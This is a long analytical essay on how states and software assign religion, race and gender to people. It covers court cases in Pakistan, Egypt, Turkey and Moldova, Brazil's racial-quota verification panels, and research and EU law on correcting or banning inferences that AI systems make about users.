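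His evidence showed membership of a community, which is easier to prove than belief. A Christian who had not been to church for years, or who belonged to a small congregation without written records, might have struggled to find similar evidence. Sami would have even more trouble, because churches and mosques do not certify that someone is a nonbeliever.

Almost five months after the judgment, Sarfaraz still did not have a corrected card. He said that NADRA asked for new documents each time he visited. He could not register the births of his four children, and a school had refused to admit his daughter without NADRA's form. He earned barely 900 rupees a day and had to spend money on every trip to the office.

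### A court order only partly carried out

Naseem Bibi, a Christian widow from Punjab, learned after her husband died in 2016 that his death certificate named him "Muhammad Iqbal Sohail" and gave his religion as Islam. She then found that NADRA had also registered her and her four children as Muslims. The local office told her to get a court order.

In October 2023 Bibi's family asked a civil court to remove "Muhammad" from her three sons' names and to correct the family's recorded religion. After several months the court ordered NADRA, Pakistan's registration authority, to correct the records. NADRA removed "Muhammad" but left "Islam" in place, Bibi says in Morning Star News' *Officials in Pakistan Defy Order to Correct Christians’ Religious ID* (2026). Officials told her that the court had mentioned only the names and that they had no authority to change the religion.

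The article calls this defiance but does not quote the order, so the officials may have followed its wording exactly. The family had asked for both changes and got only one. An order that listed each field and its required entry would have left less room for disagreement.

The attempt also made Bibi's position worse. Neighbours who heard about the case assumed the family had converted and warned them they would be treated as apostates if they tried to leave Islam. The family moved to Lahore. Bibi's identity card expired and she could not renew it properly, so her employer moved her from a monthly salary to daily wages. Her married daughter cannot get birth documents for her own children.

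In 2014 an Ahmadi woman, whom The Express Tribune calls Aimen, won a court ruling that NADRA had wrongly listed her as a Muslim. NADRA already had both her parents on file as Ahmadis, but it did not correct her entry because its internal policy had no procedure for doing so.

### Egypt's dash

Pakistan's database included Sarfaraz's religion, but a clerk had selected a different one. Egypt's computerised cards had no category for Baha'is, who follow a religion founded in nineteenth-century Iran. On handwritten documents, clerks had been able to write "Baha'i" or leave the space empty, but the computerised system accepted only Islam, Christianity and Judaism.

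Every Egyptian must get an identity document at 16, so Baha'is had to choose between a false entry and no card. Those without a card had difficulty with even basic financial and official transactions. One family described these problems in a complaint to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, published by the human rights organisation IHRDA. The family had sued the Interior Ministry in June 2004 to have "Baha'i" put on their cards and on their three daughters' birth certificates. They won in April 2006, but that December the Supreme Administrative Court overturned the ruling and held that the state had no duty to issue documents recognising their faith.

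Later litigants succeeded by asking only for a dash in place of a religion. In March 2009 the Supreme Administrative Court accepted that refusing Baha'is essential documents was discriminatory. Three days later the Interior Ministry issued a decree that allowed followers of "non-recognized" religions to obtain documents without calling themselves Muslim or Christian, according to Human Rights Watch's *Egypt Ends ID Bias against Baha'is*.

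The dash let Baha'is get a card without lying, but it did not hide their religion very well. The family's complaint described Baha'is as perhaps the only unrecognised religious community in Egypt. If nearly everyone with a dash is a Baha'i, an employer or police officer can identify a cardholder's religion from the dash almost as easily as from the word "Baha'i".

The decree also did not clearly help people who had converted from Islam to Christianity, although the ministry had refused them accurate documents too. It provided a dash for followers of unrecognised religions, but Christianity was already one of the three recognised religions. These converts needed officials to accept that they had changed religion.

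Indonesia has gone further in adding categories, but has not added one for people without a religion. In 2017 its Constitutional Court ruled that followers of indigenous beliefs could have their beliefs recorded on their identity cards, where the religion field had previously been blank. In January 2025 the same court rejected a petition from two men who wanted the law to recognise that they had no religion. It held that the state may require citizens to declare a religion or a belief in God. In Indonesia, Sami could replace "Muslim" with another faith, but could not get an entry that matched what he says about himself.

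### Sinan Işık and the religion box

Sinan Işık, a Turkish citizen, belonged to the Alevi community. Some Alevi scholars regard their faith as a separate religion, and others as the original form of Islam. Işık's identity card listed his religion as "Islam". In 2004 he asked a court in İzmir to change the entry to "Alevi", arguing that a person could not be both Alevi and Muslim.

The court asked the Directorate of Religious Affairs, the state body responsible for Islam, for its opinion. The directorate replied that the Alevi faith was an interpretation of Islam, not a religion of its own. The court therefore found no error on the card, and compared Alevis within Islam to Catholics and Protestants within Christianity. Işık lost his appeal, in which he asked, as an alternative, for the entry to be deleted because Turkey's constitution says that nobody may be compelled to reveal their beliefs.

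Turkey had changed its rules by the time the case reached the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights and not EU rectification law. From 2006, citizens could have their religion entered, amended or deleted by submitting a written statement. The government argued that Işık no longer had anything to complain about because he could leave the box blank.

In *Sinan Işık v. Turkey* (2010), six of the seven judges at the European Court of Human Rights held that freedom of religion includes the right not to disclose one's beliefs. Turks had to show their identity cards when they enrolled at school, did military service or dealt with officials, so a religion entry exposed them to possible discrimination. Leaving the entry blank did not solve this, because people without an entry would stand out against their will, and even asking for a deletion could reveal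 something about a person's attitude to religion.

The judges also criticised how Turkey had decided Işık's religion. A state has to be neutral between religions, so it may not assess whether a belief is legitimate, and the Turkish court had made such an assessment by relying on the directorate. Işık had asked for the entry to be changed to "Alevi", but the judges did not order this. They found that the violation lay in the religion box itself, whether filling it in was compulsory or optional, and suggested that removing the box could be an appropriate remedy.

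Judge Cabral Barreto dissented. He pointed out that a request to leave the religion box blank need not mention any belief, and that an Alevi, a Christian, a Jew and an atheist could all make the same request. He also objected that Işık had never asked the Turkish courts to abolish the box, so the government had not been able to defend it there.

Leaving the religion box blank reveals more about a person when few members of the main religion do the same. Suppose a district has 10,000 residents, 100 of whom are not Muslims. If all 100 leave the box blank and only 25 Muslims do, four out of five blank cards belong to non-Muslims, and an official can guess that the holder of a blank card is one of them. If 4,900 Muslims also leave it blank, the share falls to one in fifty. The dissent is right that a request for a blank names no religion, but the majority's worry is justified wherever few members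 of the main religion make that request. Deleting the box from all cards protects people whatever their neighbours would have chosen.

Turkey's government had argued that the entry was necessary for public policy and social needs, and its Constitutional Court had accepted a similar argument in 1995 by six votes to five. The European judges saw no need to record religion in civil registers or on identity cards for demographic purposes. A census or survey can count religious groups without putting each person's religion on an identity card.

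### Deleting the field from the card or from the register

The European ruling covers civil registers as well as cards, and Pakistan shows why both matter. NADRA's cards omit religion, which protects holders from guards or shopkeepers who might treat them differently because of it. But the database still contains the entry, and agencies use it to decide who qualifies for reserved jobs. The omission also means that people find errors later. Sarfaraz noticed his within months only because the clerk had changed his name too, while Parveen Bhatti's family took two and a half years to notice theirs.

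A state that keeps religion in its register could print the entry on a private receipt or have the clerk read it aloud before the applicant signs. This would help people who cannot read, and would reveal the entry only to the applicant and the clerk.

Deleting religion from the register as well would end disputes like Bibi's, but Pakistan would need another way to run its quotas, which it partly has. According to a US government report cited by the UK Home Office, students declare their religion when they apply to a school or university, and the head of the local religious community has to confirm it for non-Muslims. Employers could check applicants for reserved jobs in the same way, so that only people who claimed a reserved place would have to disclose their religion. But religious leaders would then decide who counts as a member, and a Christian who had quarrelled with the local pastor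 might lose a job over it.

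## Panels and courts that decide a person's race

Officials who decide a person's race often have only the person's appearance and other people's opinions to go on, whereas a pastor who vouches for a Christian can point to a baptism or years of attendance. South Africa once used such judgements about race to segregate its whole population. Brazil uses them today to stop people from falsely claiming jobs and university places reserved for Black candidates.

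### Appeals under apartheid

South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 gave everyone an official race, and other laws used it to determine where people could live, which schools they could attend and whom they could marry. The Act counted people as white if they obviously looked white or if others generally accepted them as white. It excluded those who looked white but were generally accepted as Coloured, a category made up mostly of people of mixed descent. Appearance and acceptance could conflict, so in 1962 parliament told officials to consider habits, education, speech and bearing as well. Some officials also pushed a pencil into a person's hair to see whether it stayed.

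People who disagreed with their classification could appeal to a board and then to the courts. In 1966 officials reclassified ten-year-old Sandra Laing, the daughter of two white parents, as Coloured because of her darker skin and curly hair. Her parents fought the decision, and she was classified as white again in 1967, after parliament made descent rather than appearance decisive for the children of white parents.

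The home affairs minister told parliament that 702 Coloured people had become white in 1985, while 19 white people and 249 Black people had become Coloured. No Black people had become white. Reclassification could let someone attend a better school or live legally with a spouse. But the boards could only move individuals between categories. An accurate classification could still be used to evict a family from its home, and everyone who wasn't reclassified stayed under the same rules until parliament repealed the Act in 1991.

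### What Brazil's panels are for

Brazil's census asks people to choose their own colour or race. Two of the options, *preto* (black) and *pardo* (brown or mixed), make up the legal category of Black people. A 2014 law reserved 20% of vacancies in competitions for federal jobs for people who declared themselves *preto* or *pardo*. Its replacement, the Presidência da República's *Lei Nº 15.142, de 3 de junho de 2025* (2025), raised the reservation to 30% but extended it to Indigenous people and to quilombolas, members of traditional Black communities that often trace their history to resistance to slavery. The Presidência da República's *Decreto Nº 12.536, de 27 de junho de 2025* (2025) sets the Black share at 25%, leaving 5% for the two new groups combined.

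Brazil's Supreme Court approved the 20% reservation in June 2017. It also approved heteroidentification, provided that panels respect human dignity and candidates have the right to respond and defend themselves. Federal prosecutors and public defenders quote these conditions in a joint critique, the Ministério Público Federal e Defensoria Pública da União's *Nota Técnica Conjunta PFDC-MPF/DPU-DNDH Nº 1/2025* (2025). Justice Luís Roberto Barroso, who wrote the leading opinion, added that self-declaration should prevail when there is reasonable doubt about a candidate's appearance. Much of the litigation since has been about who decides whether a doubt is reasonable.

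Congress disagreed about how much of this procedure to put in the 2025 law. The Senate's bill required a panel to be unanimous and give reasons before rejecting a declaration, but the lower house deleted the whole article. Costa (2025), the senator who reported on the bill for the human rights committee, argued for restoring it. He wrote that checks stop people who are neither preto nor pardo from taking reserved places, and that setting out the procedure in law gives candidates more certainty.

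The article returned, but the president vetoed three of its five items. These appear to have been regional criteria, a guaranteed appeal and the unanimity rule, judging by the order in which the news site Itabira Online lists the bill's safeguards. The decree later restored an appeal and a weaker unanimity rule.

### From declaration to decision

The Ministério da Gestão e da Inovação em Serviços Públicos' *Instrução Normativa Conjunta MGI/MIR/MPI Nº 261* (2025), issued by the ministry in charge of the civil service with two others, sets out the current procedure for federal jobs:

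1. Candidates declare their race when they register and say whether they want to compete for reserved places. They can change their minds about competing for these places until registration closes.
2. Those who qualify for the check appear before a panel of five, even if their marks would win them a place in open competition. The members must have had training on racial equality and must vary in gender and colour. The organisers publish their CVs but keep their names secret.
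3. The panel films the candidate and considers only physical features on that day. Candidates may not argue their case aloud, and the panel ignores family history, medical or genetic reports, and approvals by earlier panels. Members record their views separately, without discussion, and the majority decides.
4. A rejected candidate can appeal in writing to three new assessors, who consider the film, the first panel's opinion and the written appeal. If both panels reject the candidate but neither is unanimous, the candidate's own declaration prevails.
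5. There is no further appeal within the administration, but the candidate can go to court.

Rejected candidates may continue in open competition if their marks are high enough. A finding of fraud requires proceedings separate from the rejection. Someone found to have lied can lose a job they have already started.

Black candidates qualify for the reservation based on how others perceive them, while Indigenous and quilombola candidates prove their membership with documents and community recognition. An Indigenous candidate, for example, can submit a statement signed by three members of their people to a panel with an Indigenous majority. The prosecutors and defenders accept the use of appearance for Black candidates because they think a racial quota should depend on how society sees a person. Someone whom everyone takes for white, despite having a Black grandmother, has probably not faced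 the discrimination that the reservation is meant to offset.

The rule on split votes matters most for people whose appearance divides observers. This table gives the chance of rejection for three hypothetical candidates, assuming that they appeal if they lose and that all assessors judge independently:

| Share of assessors who would see the candidate as Black | First panel rejects | Both panels reject | Final rejection under the split-vote rule |
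|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 94% | 84% | 61% |

The rule cuts the risk for the middle candidate from 25% to 7.4%. It also gives the last candidate a 39% chance of remaining eligible, even though four in five assessors would reject them. The appeal panel is probably less independent than assumed in the table, because it has to consider the first panel's opinion.

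The rule can also produce different outcomes when the same number of assessors accept a candidate. A candidate who loses 4–1 and then 2–1 stays eligible, but one who loses 3–2 and then 3–0 does not, even though two of the eight assessors accepted the candidate in each case.

### Different answers about the same person

In 2007 the identical twins Alan and Alex Teixeira da Cunha applied to the University of Brasília through its racial quota. The panel accepted Alan as Black and rejected Alex, as Resende (2026) reports in the Correio Braziliense newspaper article *A mesma lei, respostas diferentes*. The panel judged them from photographs, so a difference in lighting or pose may have led to the different decisions. When the Supreme Court approved panels ten years later, Justice Gilmar Mendes voted with the majority but cited the twins as an example of the system's distortions.

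Panels that see candidates in person also contradict each other. In 2015, a panel accepted Camila Ferreira, a pharmacist, as parda when she applied to the state company that runs university hospitals. In 2024, a panel at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro rejected her, writing that she lacked the physical features that mark people for social exclusion. She says this phrase does not appear in the competition's rules. The reserved post stayed empty, and she lost in court.

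Another candidate, whom Resende identifies only as JSV, applied as pardo for a job at a federal appeal court in 2019. He says the assessment lasted two minutes. After the panel rejected him, he showed judges a military certificate that described him as pardo, along with approvals from two earlier competitions. On appeal he led by two votes to one, but then two more judges joined the case and he lost three to two.

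Both are clients of Caio Tirapani, a lawyer whose firm has followed more than 200 people rejected by panels since 2018. His clients are not a random sample of candidates, and nobody can calculate a rejection rate from the 200 without knowing how many people appeared before the same panels. It is also unclear from the two stories which panel was wrong, since either the approval or the rejection could be the mistake.

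Officials defend letting a panel reject someone whom an earlier panel approved by saying that each competition makes its own assessment. If one approval bound every later panel, a single lenient panel could open reserved places to someone for life. A person's appearance may also change over ten years.

These are good reasons not to treat an earlier approval as binding, but they do not justify ignoring it. If two trained panels have seen a candidate as Black and a third has not, their disagreement is evidence of the kind of doubt that Barroso thought should favour the candidate.

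### Rejection without reasons

The largest recent dispute concerns the Concurso Nacional Unificado, a joint competition for jobs in many federal bodies. The management ministry organised it, and the Cesgranrio foundation ran it. Candidates whom the panels rejected in late 2024 received only the words *não enquadrado*, roughly "not eligible".

In January 2025 federal prosecutors opened an inquiry into complaints about the process, and public defenders investigated as well. The table sets the main complaints beside the ministry's answers, both as reported by the Ministério Público Federal e Defensoria Pública da União, and the rules that have applied to new competitions since June 2025:

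| Complaint | The ministry's answer | Rule since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates received no reasons | The rules did not require detailed reasons, and a standard reply spared candidates embarrassment | The panel ticks a box on a model form, and a competition's rules may let candidates see the form |
| Candidates could not see their photographs | The photographs were only for the appeal panel's use | Candidates may see their own recording, on terms set by the competition |
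| The appeal form had too little space and took no attachments | The space was sufficient, because the appeal panel worked from the images | The appeal panel must consider the candidate's written appeal |
| Panels systematically excluded lighter-skinned Black candidates | Panels applied the legal criteria without bias | The candidate's declaration prevails if both panels are split |

The prosecutors and defenders argued that a 1999 statute already required explicit, clear and consistent reasons for any official decision that denies someone a right. If so, the ministry could not justify withholding reasons by citing its own less demanding instruction. Its concern about embarrassment is also a weak justification, because it could have given the reasons to the candidate alone.

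The complaint about lighter-skinned candidates is harder to assess. Many of these candidates may have complained because panels were biased against them, or because most difficult cases involve lighter-skinned people. To tell which, an analyst would need to know how often panels rejected candidates of each skin tone and how independent observers saw the same people.

Prosecutors asked the ministry to suspend the final results, give reasons and reopen the appeals. The ministry refused but said it would use the experience to improve future competitions.

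One candidate who was rejected without reasons asked for both panels' opinions and the images of himself. According to the Comissão Mista de Reavaliação de Informações' *Decisão CMRI nº 266/2025/CMRI/CC/PR* (2025), a ruling by the government's top body for access-to-information appeals, the ministry called the documents "preparatory" and withheld them until the competition was over. He replied that the panels had already used them to reject him. The comptroller's office sided with the ministry.

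The ministry sent him the documents on April 9, 2025, a month after it had confirmed the competition's results. Candidates had two working days to appeal against a panel's provisional decision, so the reasons came too late for him to use in his appeal.

He would not have learned much more from the new model form. It has separate boxes for confirming the declaration, rejecting it by majority and rejecting it unanimously, followed by a printed statement that the panel considered only appearance. The form shows how the panel voted, but not which features led to its decision.

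### When judges overrule a panel

Gomes and Spolle (2026), in *Heteroidentificação, judiciário e biografias coletivas*, studied 30 rulings on public-sector jobs from 2016 to 2021 by the federal appeal court for southern Brazil. The court sided with the panel in 16 rulings, against it in 11, and took no clear side in three. Panels lost about 40% of the 27 rulings in which the court took a side. This figure covers only people who sued, so it is not the share of all rejections that a court would reverse. The 30 rulings involved only 15 candidates, some of whom brought several cases.

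In 57% of the 23 rulings that dealt with the candidate's eligibility, the judges deferred to the panel as the body responsible for judging appearance. In the other 43%, they considered the candidate to be in a grey zone and gave more weight to the candidate's own declaration. One of the two chambers that usually hear these cases mostly deferred to panels, while the other mostly used the grey-zone approach. A candidate's chances may therefore have depended partly on which chamber heard the case.

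Gomes and Spolle call the grey-zone rulings part of a "silent racial backlash". They argue that some people without Black features use Brazil's history of racial mixing to claim places meant for others, and that judges' backgrounds influence how they respond. Only 3.6% of judges at this court identified as Black in a 2021 survey. But a judge who gives a candidate the benefit of reasonable doubt may be following Barroso's opinion, so one cannot infer the judge's motive from the outcome alone.

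In the Tribunal Regional Federal da 5ª Região's *Agravo de Instrumento Nº 0009326-94.2026.4.05.0000* (2026), a federal appeal judge overruled a panel's decision about a teenager who had won a place to study nursing at the Federal University of Campina Grande. The university's appeal panel had described her skin as "parda" with a light tone, but unanimously concluded that she did not look Black. The judge found this contradictory because parda is one of the categories that qualify for the quota.

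In an interim order, he annulled the rejection but did not decide her race himself. He gave the university ten days to hold a new session with different assessors, who must not learn of the court order or the earlier result. The assessors must describe her features, state their criteria and explain how the features support their conclusion. Until then, the university must let her enrol provisionally.

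The new panel will have some difficulty explaining its decision. The judge asked it to apply the census bureau's criterion for pardo, but people choose that category for themselves in the census, and no official skin tone separates pardo from white.

The other judge relied on their own view of the evidence. In the Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Rio de Janeiro's *Procedimento Comum Cível Nº 3012540-50.2025.8.19.0001/RJ* (2026), a social worker challenged a panel that had rejected her for a job with the city of Macaé. The city conceded the case, but the foundation that ran the competition defended its panel. The judge refused her request for a dermatologist's examination as unnecessary and held that her exclusion was unlawful, finding that her photographs, official documents, approvals by earlier panels and involvement in Black organisations supported her claim to be Black.

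This approach can give the candidate an answer without another panel. But it adds one more observer, who has no obvious advantage over the five on the panel and sees photographs the candidate selected. Sending the case back avoids that problem, though the new panel may reject the candidate again and give better reasons.

The Supreme Court allows both approaches. In a later ruling, quoted by the Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Rio de Janeiro, it confirmed that judges may review panels to protect the right to respond and to a defence. It treated disputes about a panel's criteria and reasons as questions of fact that depend on each competition's rules, so in practice lower courts decide them. Candidates with similar cases will probably keep getting different results.

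### Ciubotaru: asking for evidence that people can provide

Brazil's panels refuse to look at documents, while officials in Moldova required a document that one applicant, Mihai Ciubotaru, could not produce. Ciubotaru considered himself Romanian, but when he applied for a new identity card, officials told him they would not accept his form unless he wrote "Moldovan". He did so and later asked them to change the entry. They refused because his parents' records did not describe them as Romanian, and suggested that he search the archives for Romanian ancestors.

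The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2010 that Moldova had violated Ciubotaru's right to respect for private life. The court accepted that a state may ask for objective evidence of a person's ethnicity, and may refuse a claim that rests only on how the person feels. But Ciubotaru pointed to links that others could verify, such as his language and name, and Moldovan law gave him no way to use them. The law made a person's recorded ethnicity depend on how officials had classified their parents, often under Soviet rule.

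The same rule would defeat Sami if he asked for "Middle Eastern", because his parents' American records would list them as White.

The ruling does not bind Brazil, and it concerned an identity record, not a scarce job. Its reasoning still helps to separate whether a state should ask for proof from what proof it should accept, two questions that the Brazilian disputes often confuse. A state may have good reason to ask for more than a person's word, as some states do for gender entries, and still choose a form of proof that excludes honest applicants.

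### Whether self-declaration could be enough

A false claimant who gets a reserved job takes it from someone else, so the argument for outside checks is stronger for these jobs than for a census answer. Self-declaration works better when people have little to gain from lying. Some borrowers certified their own race to get modest payments from the settlement with the car lender Ally, but a permanent government job gives people a much stronger reason to lie.

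The 2025 law already provides for dismissal and referral to prosecutors over false declarations. But prosecutors have to prove that a declaration was false, and if pardo means only that a person says they are pardo, no such declaration can be false. This is a problem for defenders of self-declaration who argue that penalties would deter liars.

Panels could instead look for signs of insincerity. If someone has ticked "white" on every earlier form and "pardo" only when applying for a reserved job, the record is suspicious whatever the person looks like. This check would avoid judging faces, but it would miss people who had prepared their records in advance. It could also cast suspicion on people who came to identify as Black as adults. Federal panels could not make this check under the current rules, which allow them to consider only the candidate's appearance.

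Panels could instead call only candidates someone has complained about. This would spare most people an inspection, but candidates would have a reason to complain about anyone ranked above them.

Panels catch candidates who lie about their race, but they also decide which honest candidates look Black enough to qualify. Ferreira and JSV lost on that question, though both had passed earlier panels. Costa defends panels mainly as protection against fraud but gives no estimate of how many false claims they stop. Without one, it is impossible to say how many wrongful rejections that protection justifies.

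Scarcity justifies some outside check, since otherwise nobody could stop a person whom everyone sees as white from taking a reserved job. It is a much weaker reason to reject someone when trained observers disagree about their race, because that person may well face discrimination and the risk of excluding them unfairly is high.

### What a fair panel would need

The complaints and court decisions suggest several requirements:

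- **Purpose:** The organisers should explain why the standard suits the benefit. Appearance is a reasonable standard for a measure against discrimination based on appearance. South Africa's boards had written criteria and appeals, but nothing could make their purpose legitimate.
- **Reasons:** The panel should say which features it saw and why they led to its conclusion. Candidates should receive this explanation and the film before the deadline for appeals.
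- **A real chance to reply:** Two working days is very little time to find a lawyer and write an appeal. Candidates should also be able to attach photographs and earlier panels' decisions.
- **A fresh second look:** The appeal panel should judge the film before it learns the first result. It can then read the first panel's reasons and the candidate's reply.
- **The benefit of the doubt:** Serious disagreement between assessors, or between panels, should favour the candidate.
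- **Checks on assessors:** In the 2024 competition, the organisers released the assessors' details only the night before the assessments, about two weeks late. The new rules keep names secret, so the organisers need another way to find out whether an assessor knows a candidate.
- **Privacy:** The current rules require the organisers to publish each candidate's result online with identifying details. A private message would spare rejected candidates from public suspicion of fraud.

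The Ministério Público Federal and the Defensoria Pública da União also recommend scales for skin tone, hair texture and facial features. These might make assessors more consistent, but someone would still have to decide where on each scale a person stops being pardo. The camera or bright lighting could also change whether a candidate is classified as pardo.

Organisers could measure consistency without such scales by showing a second panel a random sample of films, including those of accepted candidates, and publishing how often the two panels agreed. If the panels disagreed about 10 of every 100 candidates, those 10 people's eligibility would have depended on which panel they got.

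## Overruling, limiting or banning machine classification

A candidate rejected by a Brazilian panel can appeal to a second panel and then go to court, but people mislabeled by a program may have nobody to complain to. Some researchers want to let people overrule the program themselves. Lawmakers and companies have stopped some kinds of automated classification, although this can make discrimination harder to detect.

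### Five seconds to correct a label

If a stranger calls Sami "she", he can say "he", and a well-meaning stranger will apologise and get it right next time. Quaresmini and Zanotti want automatic gender recognition to give people the same chance. Their program works like this:

1. It guesses the user's gender from a photograph of their face and displays the guess.
2. The user has five seconds to type "man", "woman" or "non-binary", or can leave the space blank if the guess is right.
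3. If the user types one of these three answers, it replaces the guess and nobody can dispute it.
4. If the user types nothing, or something that is not on the list, the program keeps its guess.

Quaresmini and Zanotti expect companies to keep selling automatic gender recognition and doubt that a complete ban is feasible. They do not defend the technology and want to reduce its harm in the meantime. They have built a prototype but report no trial with users.

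A user's silence is weak evidence that a guess is right. The user may have looked away, read slowly, or not wanted to type "non-binary" while someone was watching. Suppose 1,000 people use an app that guesses wrongly for 50 of them, and 20 of the 50 miss the deadline for correcting it. The other 30 correct their labels, which leaves 20 wrong labels that the app records as confirmed. Anyone who counted only the 30 corrections as errors would think the program was 97% accurate, when the true figure is 95%.

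Quaresmini and Zanotti are stricter about photographs, which the developers may reuse for training only if the user actively agrees. If they treated gender the same way, the app would leave the entry blank after five seconds. It should also leave it blank when someone types "agender", since that person has rejected the guess.

A user could also lie, for example to get a parking space reserved for women. Quaresmini and Zanotti reply that nobody should use these programs to grant or deny a service or an advantage, so users would gain nothing by lying. Their rule would bar the Australian app Giggle from using such software to decide whom to admit. Giggle's software accepted Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman, as a woman, but a person later reviewed her picture and blocked her, and she sued. The correction step would not have helped her, because the mistake was the reviewer's.

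The rule would still let an online shop use the software to send customers to its men's or women's section. Other cases are less clear. Showing a job advertisement only to people labelled as men gives them an advantage, but does not formally deny anyone a service.

Correcting labels is also more work for some people than for others. In the Instagram test, commercial services mislabelled trans men far more often than other men, and a non-binary person would have to correct a two-category program every time. Quaresmini and Zanotti acknowledge that placing this burden on marginalised people may itself be unjust, but they leave the question for later work.

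The simplest alternative is to ask people their gender. Quaresmini and Zanotti concede that their method makes the software slower and less automatic, but accept this for the sake of fairness. They add that users' corrections could help build more inclusive sets of photographs. But they argue that faces do not reveal gender, so it is unclear what a program could learn from more photographs of non-binary people, apart from stereotypes.

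They also say that the correction step is realistic only on mobile devices, in apps such as social media and online shops. A camera above a shop door can neither ask passers-by their gender nor let them correct its guess. But an app could just as easily ask users their gender as guess it. Guessing saves most users a tap but leaves those it mislabels to contradict it, whereas a blank question would treat all users alike.

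### What people can see of an inferred profile

Users never see most of the labels inferred about them. Google and Facebook have let users see some of what the companies infer for advertising, and several chatbots have a memory page where users can read and delete what the chatbot has stored about them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people were often surprised by their advertising profiles and changed entries in them.

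A memory page may not show what a chatbot has inferred. Monteiro and colleagues distinguish a memory, which is a fact taken from what the user wrote, from an inference, which goes beyond it. If Sami tells a chatbot that he takes testosterone and wants to change his passport, the memory page may list both facts but not the conclusion that he is trans. If he deletes the two memories, the chatbot could still reach that conclusion from his next conversation.

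Monteiro and colleagues studied how people react to such inferences by building a tool that draws them from a person's ChatGPT history and shows the messages behind each one. Eighteen regular users judged 215 inferences about themselves. They were more often curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or they did not want the system to have or use the information. Some wanted wrong inferences corrected or removed. Others accepted an accurate inference but wanted to limit who could use it. Participants were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider doing so. The researchers' tool produced the inferences, so the study does not show what OpenAI infers or keeps.

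In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise a user's age, gender, education or social class from a chatbot's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes a conversation. They had language models write thousands of conversations with users whose traits were stated, and trained the probes on the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, as it processed them. The gender probe was right for 94% of the invented conversations held back for testing.

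Their dashboard, TalkTuner, shows these guesses beside the chat and lets the user change them. If Sami sets "male" to 100%, the software shifts the activations in that direction and the chatbot answers again. In tests on 30 questions whose answers might depend on gender, such as how to style hair for a formal event, switching between male and female changed the answers in the expected way 93% of the time.

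Nineteen people tried it. After six turns of conversation, its guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, its guesses about the three traits combined were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women, so these two figures don't measure how accurately it guessed gender alone. The participants were few and highly educated, and the model is now old.

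The chatbot kept suggesting dresses for a party to one man who had not mentioned his gender, and the dashboard showed that the model was treating him as a woman. Three participants got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. One woman said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile". Correcting her gender would have given her a worse answer, so letting users correct a label does not remove the bias in how the model responds to that label.

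TalkTuner has no setting for ethnicity or religion. Chen and colleagues dropped "non-binary" because it was confused with sexual orientation in the invented conversations, although a user can set both "male" and "female" low. In November 2026, *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* sketched a fuller version, "Latent Mirror", an interface for inspecting and changing what a model has inferred about its user, but it was still only an idea.

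### Whether the right to rectification covers a guess

Under EU law, an inference about an identifiable person can be personal data, even if the person never supplied it. In Nowak, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were personal data, so the term also covers opinions and assessments. In 2018, European data protection regulators adopted guidelines on profiling that apply the right to rectification to both the information used to create a profile and the resulting category.

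It is harder to show that a guess is inaccurate. Suppose a company has recorded a man called Leslie as "female, 77%". The company could argue that the entry is accurate, because 77% of people with his name are women. The regulators' guidelines give a similar example, in which a surgery's computer puts a patient in a group at high risk of heart disease. If the patient never falls ill, the entry may still have been statistically correct, but the patient can add a statement to it.

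The company's argument is weaker if it drops the percentage and uses "female" to decide what to show Leslie. Under Deldits, the accuracy of data depends on its purpose, and here the purpose is to describe him. The EU's top court does not appear to have applied this test to a gender or race that software has inferred.

Leslie may find it easier to object to the profiling. If the company uses the label for direct marketing, it must stop when he objects, whether or not the label is accurate. The law gives religion and race stronger protection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that European regulators hold that an inference about a sensitive trait can count as sensitive data. A company would then need Sami's explicit consent, or another exception, before recording him as a Muslim. Otherwise, he could demand that it delete the entry, and he would not have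 to tell it what he believes.

These rights are of little use if nothing is stored. For example, a camera system that infers a passer-by's gender to choose an advertisement, then discards the result, leaves no record to correct.

### What the EU's AI Act bans

Since February 2, 2025, the EU AI Act's *Article 5* (2024) has banned systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data includes measurements of a person's face, voice, walk or typing rhythm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

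The ban is narrower than it sounds. Names and addresses are not biometric data, so a program that labels Sami a Muslim because of his name falls outside it, as does one that reacts to a headscarf or a cross. The Future of Privacy Forum lists other limits:

- **Groups:** The ban covers only systems that categorise individuals, so it does not apply to one that estimates the make-up of a crowd without singling anyone out.
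- **Datasets:** Developers may label or filter biometric data that they obtained lawfully, for example to check that training photographs include enough people from each group.
- **Police work:** The exception for labelling and filtering also covers law enforcement, such as sorting images to identify victims of abuse.
- **Minor features:** The ban does not cover a feature that cannot work without another commercial service and is technically necessary to it. One example is a filter that lets shoppers see how a product would look on them.

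European Commission guidelines from 2025 would ban a system that claims to detect race from a voice, or religion from a face or tattoos, but not one that sorts people by skin or eye colour. A company could therefore avoid the word "race" and get much the same result by sorting people by skin colour. The Future of Privacy Forum also raises the problem of systems that avoid naming a sensitive trait but allow similar outcomes.

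The distinction between race and ethnic origin causes a similar difficulty. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat inferring race from biometric data as banned, but inferring ethnic origin as "high-risk", which means it is allowed under stricter rules. One of their high-risk examples is a set of airport cameras that sorts travellers by ethnic origin. If the cameras labelled Sami "Middle Eastern", it would be hard to say whether they had inferred his race or his ethnic origin.

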